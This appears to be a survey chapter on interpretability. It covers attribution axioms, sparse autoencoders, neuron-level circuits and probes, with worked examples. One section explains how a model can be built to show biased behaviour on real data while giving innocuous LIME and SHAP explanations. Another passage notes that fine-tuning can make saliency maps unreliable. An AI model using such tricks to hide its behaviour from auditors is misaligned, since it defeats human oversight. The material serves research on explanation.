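With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a probability of about 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, exceeding 90% takes about 20,000 runs.

A user who only wants to know how removing the whole watermark changes the model's output needs one extra run, with the watermark blanked out. This method is called occlusion, and its score is defined as that change.

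Another response is to give up some of the axioms. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider methods that satisfy completeness and linearity and give a score of zero to any input the model ignores. For smooth models, they prove that all such methods give the gradient times the input's difference from the baseline, plus a remainder. Under a continuity condition, the remainder is small when the model is nearly linear. They consider this too restrictive and keep only linearity. In one version of their approach, for two inputs between 0 and 1, an input's score is the model's average output when that input keeps its value and the other varies from 0 to 1. For x₁ · x₂ at (1, 1), each input scores 0.5, but x₁ also scores 0.5 in a model that outputs x₂ and ignores x₁.

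### One function, two mechanisms

Sundararajan and colleagues propose another axiom, implementation invariance, which requires that two networks get the same attributions if they give the same output for every input, even if they compute it differently. They argue that attribution assigns credit for an output to the inputs, regardless of the steps in between. Training can also produce different weights for the same function by chance, and they think attributions should not depend on which weights result.

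Gradients satisfy the axiom because a function has the same gradient however a network computes it. Integrated Gradients therefore satisfies it too. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds SHAP and SmoothGrad to the methods that satisfy it, but LRP does not satisfy it. The axiom is still in use. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) proves that its new method satisfies it.

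Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate LRP's failure with two networks:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g compute the same function, and both output 1 at (3, 1). Integrated Gradients gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for both. LRP divides the output in proportion to what the last neuron receives from each input, leaving out constants. In f, the neuron receives 3 and −1, so the scores are 1.5 and −0.5. In g, it receives 2 and −1, so the scores are 2 and −1.

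An invariant method can't tell two mechanisms apart if they compute the same function. Suppose one network multiplies x₁ by x₂, and another computes

((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²) / 4

The first network multiplies x₁ and x₂, while the second computes the same product from the squares of their sum and difference. Every implementation-invariant method therefore gives the two networks the same scores. Methods without this invariance may also fail to distinguish them. At (2, 1), for example, LRP gives both inputs a score of 1 in both networks if it treats a square as a number multiplied by itself and splits relevance equally between factors.

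Whether this invariance is a defect depends on what the explanation is for. If two models would give the same decision on every possible loan application, a rejected applicant has no reason to want a different explanation from each. A developer who wants to know which part of a network to change has to look inside the models to distinguish them. It is therefore reasonable for attribution to leave internal differences to other methods, provided that nobody infers a mechanism from the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues say that they have not addressed interactions between inputs or the logic the network uses.

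The axiom also applies only to networks that give the same output on every input. A method that satisfies it can still produce different scores for two networks that agree on a test set but differ elsewhere.

### Disagreement between methods and between models

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several attribution methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Almost all of them thought that scores were not comparable between methods, and looked instead at the top-ranked inputs, their order and the signs of their scores.

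Krishna and colleagues measured how much attribution methods agree on which inputs matter most. If two methods' top-five lists share four inputs, two of them in the same position, the methods' agreement is 0.8 and their rank agreement is 0.4. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On images, the correlation between rankings was 0.90 for LIME and Kernel SHAP, which ranked patches, and 0.001 for Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which ranked pixels.

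Two methods can give different results without either being wrong, but users need a reason to prefer one, and few have it. When Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they resolve such disagreements, in 86% of the answers they described an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know.

Benchmarks provide limited guidance on which method to choose. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 methods on eight image networks and finds that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably hold for transformers. For text, *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examines whether methods disagree because they favour certain words or positions.

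Retraining a model can also change how the same method ranks its inputs. When two inputs are strongly correlated, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, a model can use either one to much the same effect, so one training run may rely more on income and the next more on the ratio. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking of such inputs by overall importance can at once reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and put every pair of inputs in order. Rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. Averaging over at least 25 models reduced reversals to below 1%, but produces ties between equally useful inputs. So even if a score is right about one trained model, it can be a poor guide to which input matters in the data.

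### Fooling LIME and SHAP

Developers can also manipulate attributions deliberately. Many of the altered inputs that LIME and SHAP use look nothing like real data. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited this by building classifiers of the form

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise

In an experiment with records of criminal defendants, Slack and colleagues combined a biased classifier, which predicted the risk of reoffending from race alone, with a harmless one, which used an invented input that had no correlation with race. They trained a random forest to distinguish real records from altered ones, so that the biased classifier handled the real records and the harmless one handled the altered ones. The combined classifier still discriminated by race on real records, but LIME and SHAP produced innocuous explanations because they relied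 heavily on the harmless classifier's outputs.

The attack requires a dishonest developer, but models built in good faith have a milder version of the same problem, because their outputs on unrealistic inputs affect the scores even though nobody will use the models on such inputs. Methods that use a network's internals are vulnerable too. Taimeskhanov and Garreau cite one study that fine-tuned a model to make its saliency maps unreliable, and another that found some methods' maps do not depend on the model at all.

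### Whether attributions help people predict a model

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its outputs on new inputs, a property researchers call simulatability. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested it with 32 undergraduates. In one version, the students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs on new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In another version, they predicted how the model would respond to an edited input. The study balanced cases the model got right with cases it got wrong, so that students could not succeed just by knowing the correct answer.

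LIME raised students' accuracy by about 11 percentage points for a model that predicted people's income from a table of facts about them. The students' average before any explanations was 71%. For a model that classified film reviews, the gain was 1 point, which could easily be chance. The students' ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger experiment, with 1,150 online participants. Participants studied pictures alongside a model's answers, and some groups also saw heat maps. They then predicted the model's answers for new pictures without heat maps. One model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. After three rounds of training, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted its answers 84% of the time, compared with 63% for people who had seen none.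 For a model that classified leaves, SmoothGrad maps raised participants' accuracy from 79% to 86%. For a model that often confused two species of fox, none of the tested methods helped.

Colin and colleagues suggest that the heat maps failed on the foxes because they show only where the evidence is, not what it is. People can guess the rule when a map highlights the snow behind a wolf, but when it highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, they still don't know what about the ears matters. Across the three tasks, maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. But there were only three tasks, and the foxes may simply have been the hardest. A common test of faithfulness (how well an explanation matches what the model computes) did not predict which methods would help.

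Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found that they sometimes improved performance but often had no effect or made it worse. The maps usually helped people judge the AI only when it was wrong, and judge the image only when the AI was right. The choice of attribution method made little difference. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), people who used an AI with heat maps to classify dog breeds did worse than the AI alone. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes a study in which saliency maps did not help people predict how a vision-language model would answer questions about pictures.

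Because such studies are hard to scale, researchers have begun to replace the human participants with language models. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can predict the output without using the explanation.

### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 for using models whose computations people can understand directly. According to Hase and Bansal's summary, she regards post-hoc explanations as potentially misleading approximations of a model's true computations. If a simple explanation matched a complex model on every input, it could replace the model. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong on some inputs, and the user may not know which.

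This proposal is practical for a credit model with twenty inputs, but less so for a language model. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, including Rudin, prefer interpretable models where feasible (*Position*, 2026). But they say that no interpretable design is known for large language models, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available. Gao and colleagues are more hopeful about newer designs.

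Moshkovitz and colleagues count mechanistic interpretability and sparse autoencoders among the post-hoc methods, although they mainly criticize methods that promise practical use rather than scientific understanding. Rudin's argument applies to much mechanistic work, because a sparse autoencoder reproduces activations only approximately and a circuit leaves out most of the network. The argument doesn't apply to exact statements, such as the breakdown of the "cat" logit into contributions from heads and MLPs.

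When a mechanistic account is approximate, researchers can put the simplified part into the network and measure how much the output changes. This shows the error only on the inputs they test. LIME users can also measure how well the linear model fits the network's outputs, but a good fit is no evidence about the steps inside the network.

### What attribution does well

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had experience with explanation methods. About 71% reported using input attribution. About 76% said that explanation methods had helped at least moderately, though people with good experiences may have been more likely to respond. But 44% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

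Attribution is popular partly because it takes little compute and is easy to apply. An auditor can use occlusion or LIME without seeing a company's weights, whereas a mechanistic study requires the weights or activations. People affected by a decision also often ask which parts of the input counted, compared with some stated alternative, and attribution addresses that question.

These advantages are smaller for large language models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls attribution for such models largely an open problem. The same prompt can produce different answers, gradients take a lot of compute for the largest models, and it isn't clear whether to score tokens, passages or whole documents.

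Attribution has been most convincing when researchers use it to form a suspicion and then check that suspicion directly. In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to study a classifier that recognised horses in photographs. The heat maps highlighted a copyright tag in the corner of some horse pictures. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the picture "horse".

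Sundararajan and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to help find a design flaw in a network that predicts the activity of molecules. The method gave identical scores to several atoms in the same molecule, although they were bonded to different atoms. The researchers then inspected the architecture and found that it could not distinguish between atoms of the same type that had the same number of each kind of bond.

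## Neurons, directions and sparse features as units of explanation

A heat map can show that a model relied on the ears of a fox, but not what the model computed from them. To describe the computation, researchers need units, which are parts of the network that they can name, measure and change. Single neurons are the obvious candidates, but in the early 2020s much of the field concluded that they were too hard to interpret and began training extra networks to find better units. In 2026 several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

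### Features and inputs

A feature is a property that the network represents internally. In the bank's loan model, income is an input because it is a field on the form, whether or not the model uses it. "Spends more than they earn" would be a feature if the model represented it internally, even though no field on the form contains it. Many papers on attribution call inputs "features", so "feature attribution" in their titles means input attribution.

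The simplest way for a network to represent a feature is with one neuron, whose activation gives the feature's strength. More generally, a feature can be a direction in activation space. If d is a vector of length 1 in that direction and x is the vector of activations, the feature's strength is the dot product d · x. For two neurons with activations x = (3, 4) and a feature with direction d = (0.6, 0.8), the strength is 0.6 · 3 + 0.8 · 4 = 5. A single neuron is the special case where d is 1 for that neuron and 0 for all others.

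This scheme assumes that representations are linear, so doubling a vector doubles the feature's strength, and adding two vectors represents both features together. Some features may need several dimensions. According to a note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal, most mechanistic methods could adapt to such features with little change, but would fail if representations were not linear at all.

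It's harder to say which properties count as features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) tentatively suggests those to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Nobody can apply this test directly, because it refers to a larger network than the one under study. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions the underlying assumption that a long enough list of features would completely describe a model.

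### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014, has a neuron that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, Anthropic researchers found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. When one is active, a researcher can't tell from its activation which of these inputs is present.

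Elhage and colleagues use superposition to explain why some neurons respond to several unrelated features. A network may have more useful features to represent than it has dimensions, so it represents them as directions that overlap slightly. This works as long as few features are active at once.

Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how. Place their directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

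If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the activation vector is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative values are errors caused by the overlap between directions, and a ReLU sets them to zero.

If the first two features are both active, the vector is d₁ + d₂ = (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. After the ReLU, the network reads each active feature at half its true strength. If all three are active, the vectors cancel and every reading is 0.

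How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. If three features are each active independently on 1% of inputs, about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active on 30% of inputs, that share is about 33%.

Both neurons in this example are polysemantic. The first neuron's activation is 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the others. The second neuron's activation is 0.87 for the second feature and −0.87 for the third.

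Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of numbers into fewer dimensions and then restore it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions, and b can subtract small positive errors that the ReLU alone would let through. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on features that were always active kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

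Large networks have room for far more nearly perpendicular directions. In 4,096 dimensions, the dot product of two random directions of length 1 is typically about 0.016. Even with 100 features active at full strength, the total error in reading any one feature is typically only about 0.16.

*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) cites growing evidence that neural networks encode features in superposition. But polysemantic neurons alone don't prove it. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways they can arise. In the simplest, the feature directions are at right angles to each other but not aligned with the neurons. For example, two features with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) fit into two dimensions without overlap, yet each neuron responds to both.

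### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features overlap, a researcher has to work out their directions from the activations. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network trained to do this. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers f, one for each item in a dictionary:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

Its decoder then tries to restore the original vector from the list:

x̂ = Df + b

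Here E and D are matrices, and b and c are vectors of constants, all learned in training. Each column of D is the direction of one dictionary item, and fᵢ is the strength of item i. Over a large collection of activations, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which favours explaining each activation with few items. The columns of D usually have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise halving every fᵢ and doubling the length of every column would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

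Suppose an SAE has learned the three directions from the example, with b and c at zero and λ = 0.1. When only the first feature is active, f is (1, 0, 0), the reconstruction is perfect, and the loss is 0.1. An output of 0.95 instead of 1 would lower the loss slightly, to 0.0025 + 0.095 = 0.0975, so the penalty pushes the SAE to underestimate feature strengths. When the first two features are active, f is (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the decoder restores only half of the vector. Newer designs reduce the underestimation caused by the penalty, for instance by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* largest entries of f.

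The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary and the value of λ. The Llama Scope SAEs for Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B have 32,768 dictionary items, eight times the 4,096 dimensions of the vectors they decompose. Settings that lower the training loss don't always produce more useful features, as Anthropic researchers warned in a 2024 update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, so people still have to inspect the results.

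Training produces numbered, unlabeled items. To label an item, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what those texts have in common. They can also check which tokens' logits the item's direction raises. When there are thousands or millions of items, a language model usually writes the descriptions, and researchers can test each description by having a second model predict the item's activations from it alone.

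### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), Anthropic researchers applied SAEs to a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons. They focused on a dictionary of 4,096 items. A human rater scored how well a hypothesis about each item or neuron fitted its behaviour, on a scale up to 14. The median item scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0. The researchers thought the main remaining obstacle to applying the method to large models was engineering, not science.

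In May 2024, Anthropic applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* (Lee, 2024) describes features for immunology, coding errors and the Golden Gate Bridge, and others related to deception, racism and bioweapons. The bridge feature responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. For 24 hours, Anthropic let the public use a version of Claude with this feature's vector added to its representation of every word, and the chatbot brought up the bridge whatever it was asked.

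### Defects of sparse autoencoders

Enlarging a dictionary tends to split its features. A single feature for cats might be replaced by separate features for kittens, cartoon cats and Persian cats. Each dictionary may be accurate at its own level of detail, but in that case the number of features depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents "starts with s" and the word "short" by orthogonal unit directions p and q, so that its activation on "short" is p + q. A dictionary with separate items for p and q uses each at strength 1, which gives a penalty of 2λ. A single unit-length item along p + q reconstructs the same vector at strength 1.41, which reduces the penalty to 1.41λ. The sparsity penalty therefore favours an SAE whose "short" item absorbs the first letter. The "starts with s" item then does not activate on "short",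 although its label seems right for most other words, so anyone using it as a detector will miss cases without knowing why.

The features an SAE finds also depend on the training run, because training starts from random numbers and different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a 2026 overview, reports that different teams have published conflicting feature maps of the same model. It adds that features often turned out, on closer inspection, to be vaguer than their labels. A feature labelled "God", for example, might also respond to any vaguely religious text, and to some text with no apparent connection.

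The reconstruction also leaves out information. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing a model's activations in one layer with the output of one of the best SAEs of the time usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Papers made the damage look small by reporting it as a rise in loss, the average prediction error. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because reducing loss takes much more training when it is already low.

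SAEs also produce plausible features for networks with random weights, and simpler methods trained on labelled examples outperform SAEs on many practical tasks. By 2025, these problems had made it unclear whether SAEs were worth using instead of neurons.

### Circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons and SAE features as units for finding circuits. They used the activations of individual neurons. They argue that earlier comparisons were wrong to use the values in an MLP's output, which is the sum of what all its neurons add to the residual stream.

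Rotating the axes of the residual stream doesn't change what the model computes, as long as all the weights that read from or write to the stream are adjusted to match, so no single axis has a special role. Inside the MLP, however, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotation can change the result. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the same vector by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1). The neuron axes are therefore part of the computation, and researchers call such axes a privileged basis.

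Arora and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, which has more than 450,000 MLP neurons, on matching verbs to subjects. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They ranked neurons by component attribution, kept the top ones and replaced the rest with their average activations. They then measured the circuit in two ways:

faithfulness = share of the model's preference for the right verb that remains when only the circuit works normally

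completeness = share that remains when everything except the circuit works normally

Both shares are measured relative to a model in which every unit has its average value. A perfect circuit scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. Suppose the full model favours the right verb by 4 logits, the fully averaged model by 0, the circuit alone by 3.8 and the model without the circuit by 0.2. The scores are then 0.95 and 0.05. "Completeness" here is unrelated to the axiom of the same name for input attribution.

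Circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. They were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features when ranked with Integrated Gradients. Ranking with RelP, a method related to LRP, removed this difference and needed one backward pass instead of ten. With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons came close to perfect scores, where the same neuron at different token positions is counted separately.

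In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons that map the city to its state, and changed the model's answer by altering them. Circuits made of neurons can therefore be as small as circuits made of SAE features, and neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. But this evidence does not establish that each neuron has a single meaning, because a neuron in a circuit for verbs can also do unrelated work elsewhere.

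### Rereading the cat-and-car neuron

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its best-known evidence. He had co-authored the 2020 paper that presented the cat-and-car neuron as a textbook example of polysemanticity, and in 2019 he and Chris Olah had found the circuit that the paper used to introduce superposition. In his account, the cat-and-car neuron detects a pointed, V-like shape. It also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

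The circuit from 2019 seemed to show a car feature spreading across dog neurons and later neurons recovering it, but Cammarata reports that no later neuron uses that combination. He attributes much of the remaining confusion in InceptionV1 to its design. When he retrained it with modern architectural improvements, keeping its size and data the same, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* had earlier reported that a different activation function raised the share of neurons that people could quickly interpret from 35% to 60%, though it may have hidden other features.

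In language models, a neuron can do one job when its activation is positive and another when it is negative, so Cammarata counts the two signs separately and calls them poles. In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He attributes most of the apparent mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends its role step by step during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy".

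Other neurons appear to respond to a mixture of unrelated inputs only because researchers haven't looked closely enough. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron that responded to "pr", to encoded web addresses and to some Bengali. When decoded, the addresses contained words with "pr".

The 90% figure is far higher than the 1.7% of GPT-2 XL neurons that Cammarata's team judged interpretable in a 2023 project at OpenAI. Mowshowitz warns that the two numbers don't measure the same thing. The models differ, and in 2023 a neuron counted as interpretable only if a short explanation by GPT-4 captured more than half of the variation in its activation. Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. This is a large increase for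 the same model, but the standard of success changed along with the tools, so it's unclear how much of the increase comes from each.

### Measurements on larger models

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, followed in November. It covers Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues also found that most neurons had a single kind of role in the surrounding circuits, or one that clearly dominated, though some were polysemantic.

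AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron they studied. Using only the description, another model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, they repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could fix. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. All these results are best for strong activations, and a description may be of little use for weak ones.

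inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first measurement on 23 models, asking how many neurons each must keep for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share but a greater number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. So even if every neuron in a large model has a clear label, a nearly full account of one predicted token involves hundreds of thousands of them.

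In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied neurons by what they add to the residual stream rather than what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for a prompt about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron adds "John". An automated description based on the texts that activate the neuron does not mention the name.

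If superposition had assigned a neuron two unrelated features, we would expect the fixed vector it adds to contain some of both. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is good evidence against arbitrary mixing in what neurons add, but the count would miss any concept that their tool for translating vectors into words cannot express.

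They also tested two other objections to using neurons as units of explanation. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so knowledge of a fact is spread out, but those neurons could still be interpreted because they mostly represented concepts related to the fact.

### Nanda's objections

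Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but not a major change to the overall picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Nanda thinks that the essay defines "one meaning" too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

Cammarata partly concedes the point in the essay, writing that the percentages shift with the treatment of weak activations and with what counts as one thing, such as the same idiom in two languages. He considers the reason things share a neuron more important than the count. In a passage quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he calls monosemanticity "almost the wrong question" and suggests asking what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out. That is a reasonable research programme, but it makes the 90% figure hard to use as evidence.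 Even if "iy" and "do it yourself" count as one job because training connected them, the neuron's behaviour will still surprise someone who reads the label "iy".

Nanda also worries, Hindustan Times reports, that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. In a deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects and one for socks might together form part of a plan to take over the world. The 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a token form about 41 billion pairs, and a list of labels for individual neurons doesn't cover what the pairs do.

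Cammarata answers that explanations constrain one another, so each neuron becomes easier to check as researchers understand its neighbours. If so, mapping a whole network might be easier than searching for one dangerous feature, but nobody has yet mapped a large model completely enough to test this.

### The model's units or the analyst's

Neurons have a clear advantage over SAE features because they are the same for everyone who analyzes a model, whereas two SAEs trained on that model may learn different dictionaries. A feature is more likely to belong to the model itself if it reappears in dictionaries with different sizes and random initializations, and if later parts of the network use it. If Cammarata is right that nothing in the network uses the combination of dog neurons, the hidden car feature existed only in the researchers' interpretation.

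Finding the same neuron does not establish what it means, because the analyst still chooses the label, and people are good at finding a common theme after the fact. Hyperdimensional gives the hypothetical example of a neuron that responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, and offers "manufactured in Italy" as the common theme. A label is more credible when it correctly predicts new cases, especially ones that a rival label gets wrong. For example, "pointed shapes" correctly predicts that a neuron will respond to the corner of a pool table, which the rival label "cats and cars" does not, and that it will not respond to the face of a dobermann.

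A neuron's label passes more easily when tested on random text than on closely related inputs. The label "Colorado" could pass on random text even if the neuron responded to every western state. A stricter test would fix the label first, include weak activations and closely related inputs, and repeat the procedure on random directions to see how often they receive equally good labels. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to check the 90% estimate.

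Experiments that change the unit provide a different kind of evidence, but boosting it is weak evidence on its own. Adding the bridge vector made Claude talk about the bridge, but any vector pointing roughly the same way might have done so, even one the model never uses as a separate unit. Suppressing the unit during ordinary use is more informative, because it tests whether the model loses the ability that the label predicts and keeps the others.

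## Reading what activations encode with concept vectors, probes and lenses

Neurons and SAE features are unlabeled, so researchers have to work out what each one represents. With concept vectors and probes, researchers first choose a property, such as "striped" or "plural", and then look for it in the activations. Lenses translate an activation into words from the model's vocabulary, so researchers don't have to choose a property beforehand.

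All of these methods can detect information that does not affect the model's answer. A layer encodes a property if a simple classifier can predict the property from the layer's activations on new inputs. The model uses that encoding for a task if changing only that property in the activations changes the model's output on the task.

### Concept activation vectors

A heat map scores pixels, but a user may want to know whether stripes in general make a classifier more likely to answer "zebra". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method for such questions called TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. It has five steps:

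1. Collect pictures that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector v has length 1 and points straight across the classifier's boundary, towards the striped side.
4. For each picture of a zebra, calculate how fast the "zebra" logit h rises as the activation moves along v.
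5. Report the share of zebra pictures for which it rises.

In symbols, the last two steps are

S(x) = ∇h(x) · v

TCAV score = (number of zebra pictures with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra pictures)

Suppose the layer has two neurons and v = (0.6, 0.8). If the gradients for three zebra pictures are (2, 1), (1, −0.5) and (−1, 0.5), the values of S are 2, 0.2 and −0.2, and the score is 2/3. The score depends only on the sign of S, so the second picture counts as much as the first.

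Like saliency maps, TCAV uses gradients, but it takes them along a direction inside the network instead of for each pixel. It also describes a whole class rather than one image.

Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer, they used this test to reject a high score for "dotted" in the zebra class. The vector also depends on what the example pictures have in common. When the researchers used a vector for "CEO" to sort pictures of stripes, pinstripes ranked highest, probably because the vector represented suits as much as executives.

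Kim and colleagues compared TCAV with saliency maps by training four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into them. The captions were correct more often for some networks than for others. They then tested each network on pictures without captions, where accuracy would drop if the network had relied on the captions. TCAV scores closely matched the results. But when 50 people judged from saliency maps whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing, and they were as confident when wrong as when right. The comparison covers only two kinds of saliency map and one artificial task. It also favored TCAV, which received the two candidate concepts in advance.

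### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier of the same kind, trained on a model's activations:

probability of the property = σ(w · x + b)

Here σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and training determines the values of w and b. With w = (0.6, 0.8), b = −4 and x = (3, 4), w·x + b is 1 and the probability is about 73%.

The first three steps of TCAV train a probe, and w scaled to length 1 is a concept activation vector. TCAV then measures how shifting the activations along this vector changes an output, while probing studies usually report the classifier's accuracy on new examples. For language models, researchers typically train the probe on the residual stream at one layer and token position. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), probes have recovered the grammatical structure of sentences, facts about the world, whether a statement is true, and the right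 answer when the model gives a wrong one. Such results have made probes attractive as safety monitors.

A probe can score well by memorising that words such as "cat" and "sofa" are nouns, without using a general representation of nouns. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a check called a control task, in which researchers give each word a random label and train the same probe on those labels. A probe that reaches 97% on nouns and verbs but 95% on random labels has mostly memorised. If it reaches only 60% on random labels, the 97% is much better evidence of a general representation.

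Researchers prefer linear probes partly because a more complex probe may compute the property itself instead of reading it from the activations. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey, quotes a warning that a complex probe might infer features that the network does not use. Linear probes reduce this risk but do not remove it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes could recover linguistic properties from models that had no way to use those properties for their task, and could even recover a property that was random noise in the training data. Such information can remain if it does no harm, because training changes the weights to improve the outputs.

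### Encoded but not used

Suppose a model has to continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "has" or "have", and the activation in one layer consists of two numbers. The first, x₁, is 1 if the subject is a person and −1 if it is a thing. The second, x₂, is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. The later layers compute

preference for "have" over "has" = 2 · x₂

For the secretaries, x is (1, 1) and the preference is 2. A probe for "person" with the direction w = (1, 0) is right every time. To remove this direction, a researcher subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

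x′ = x − (w · x) · w

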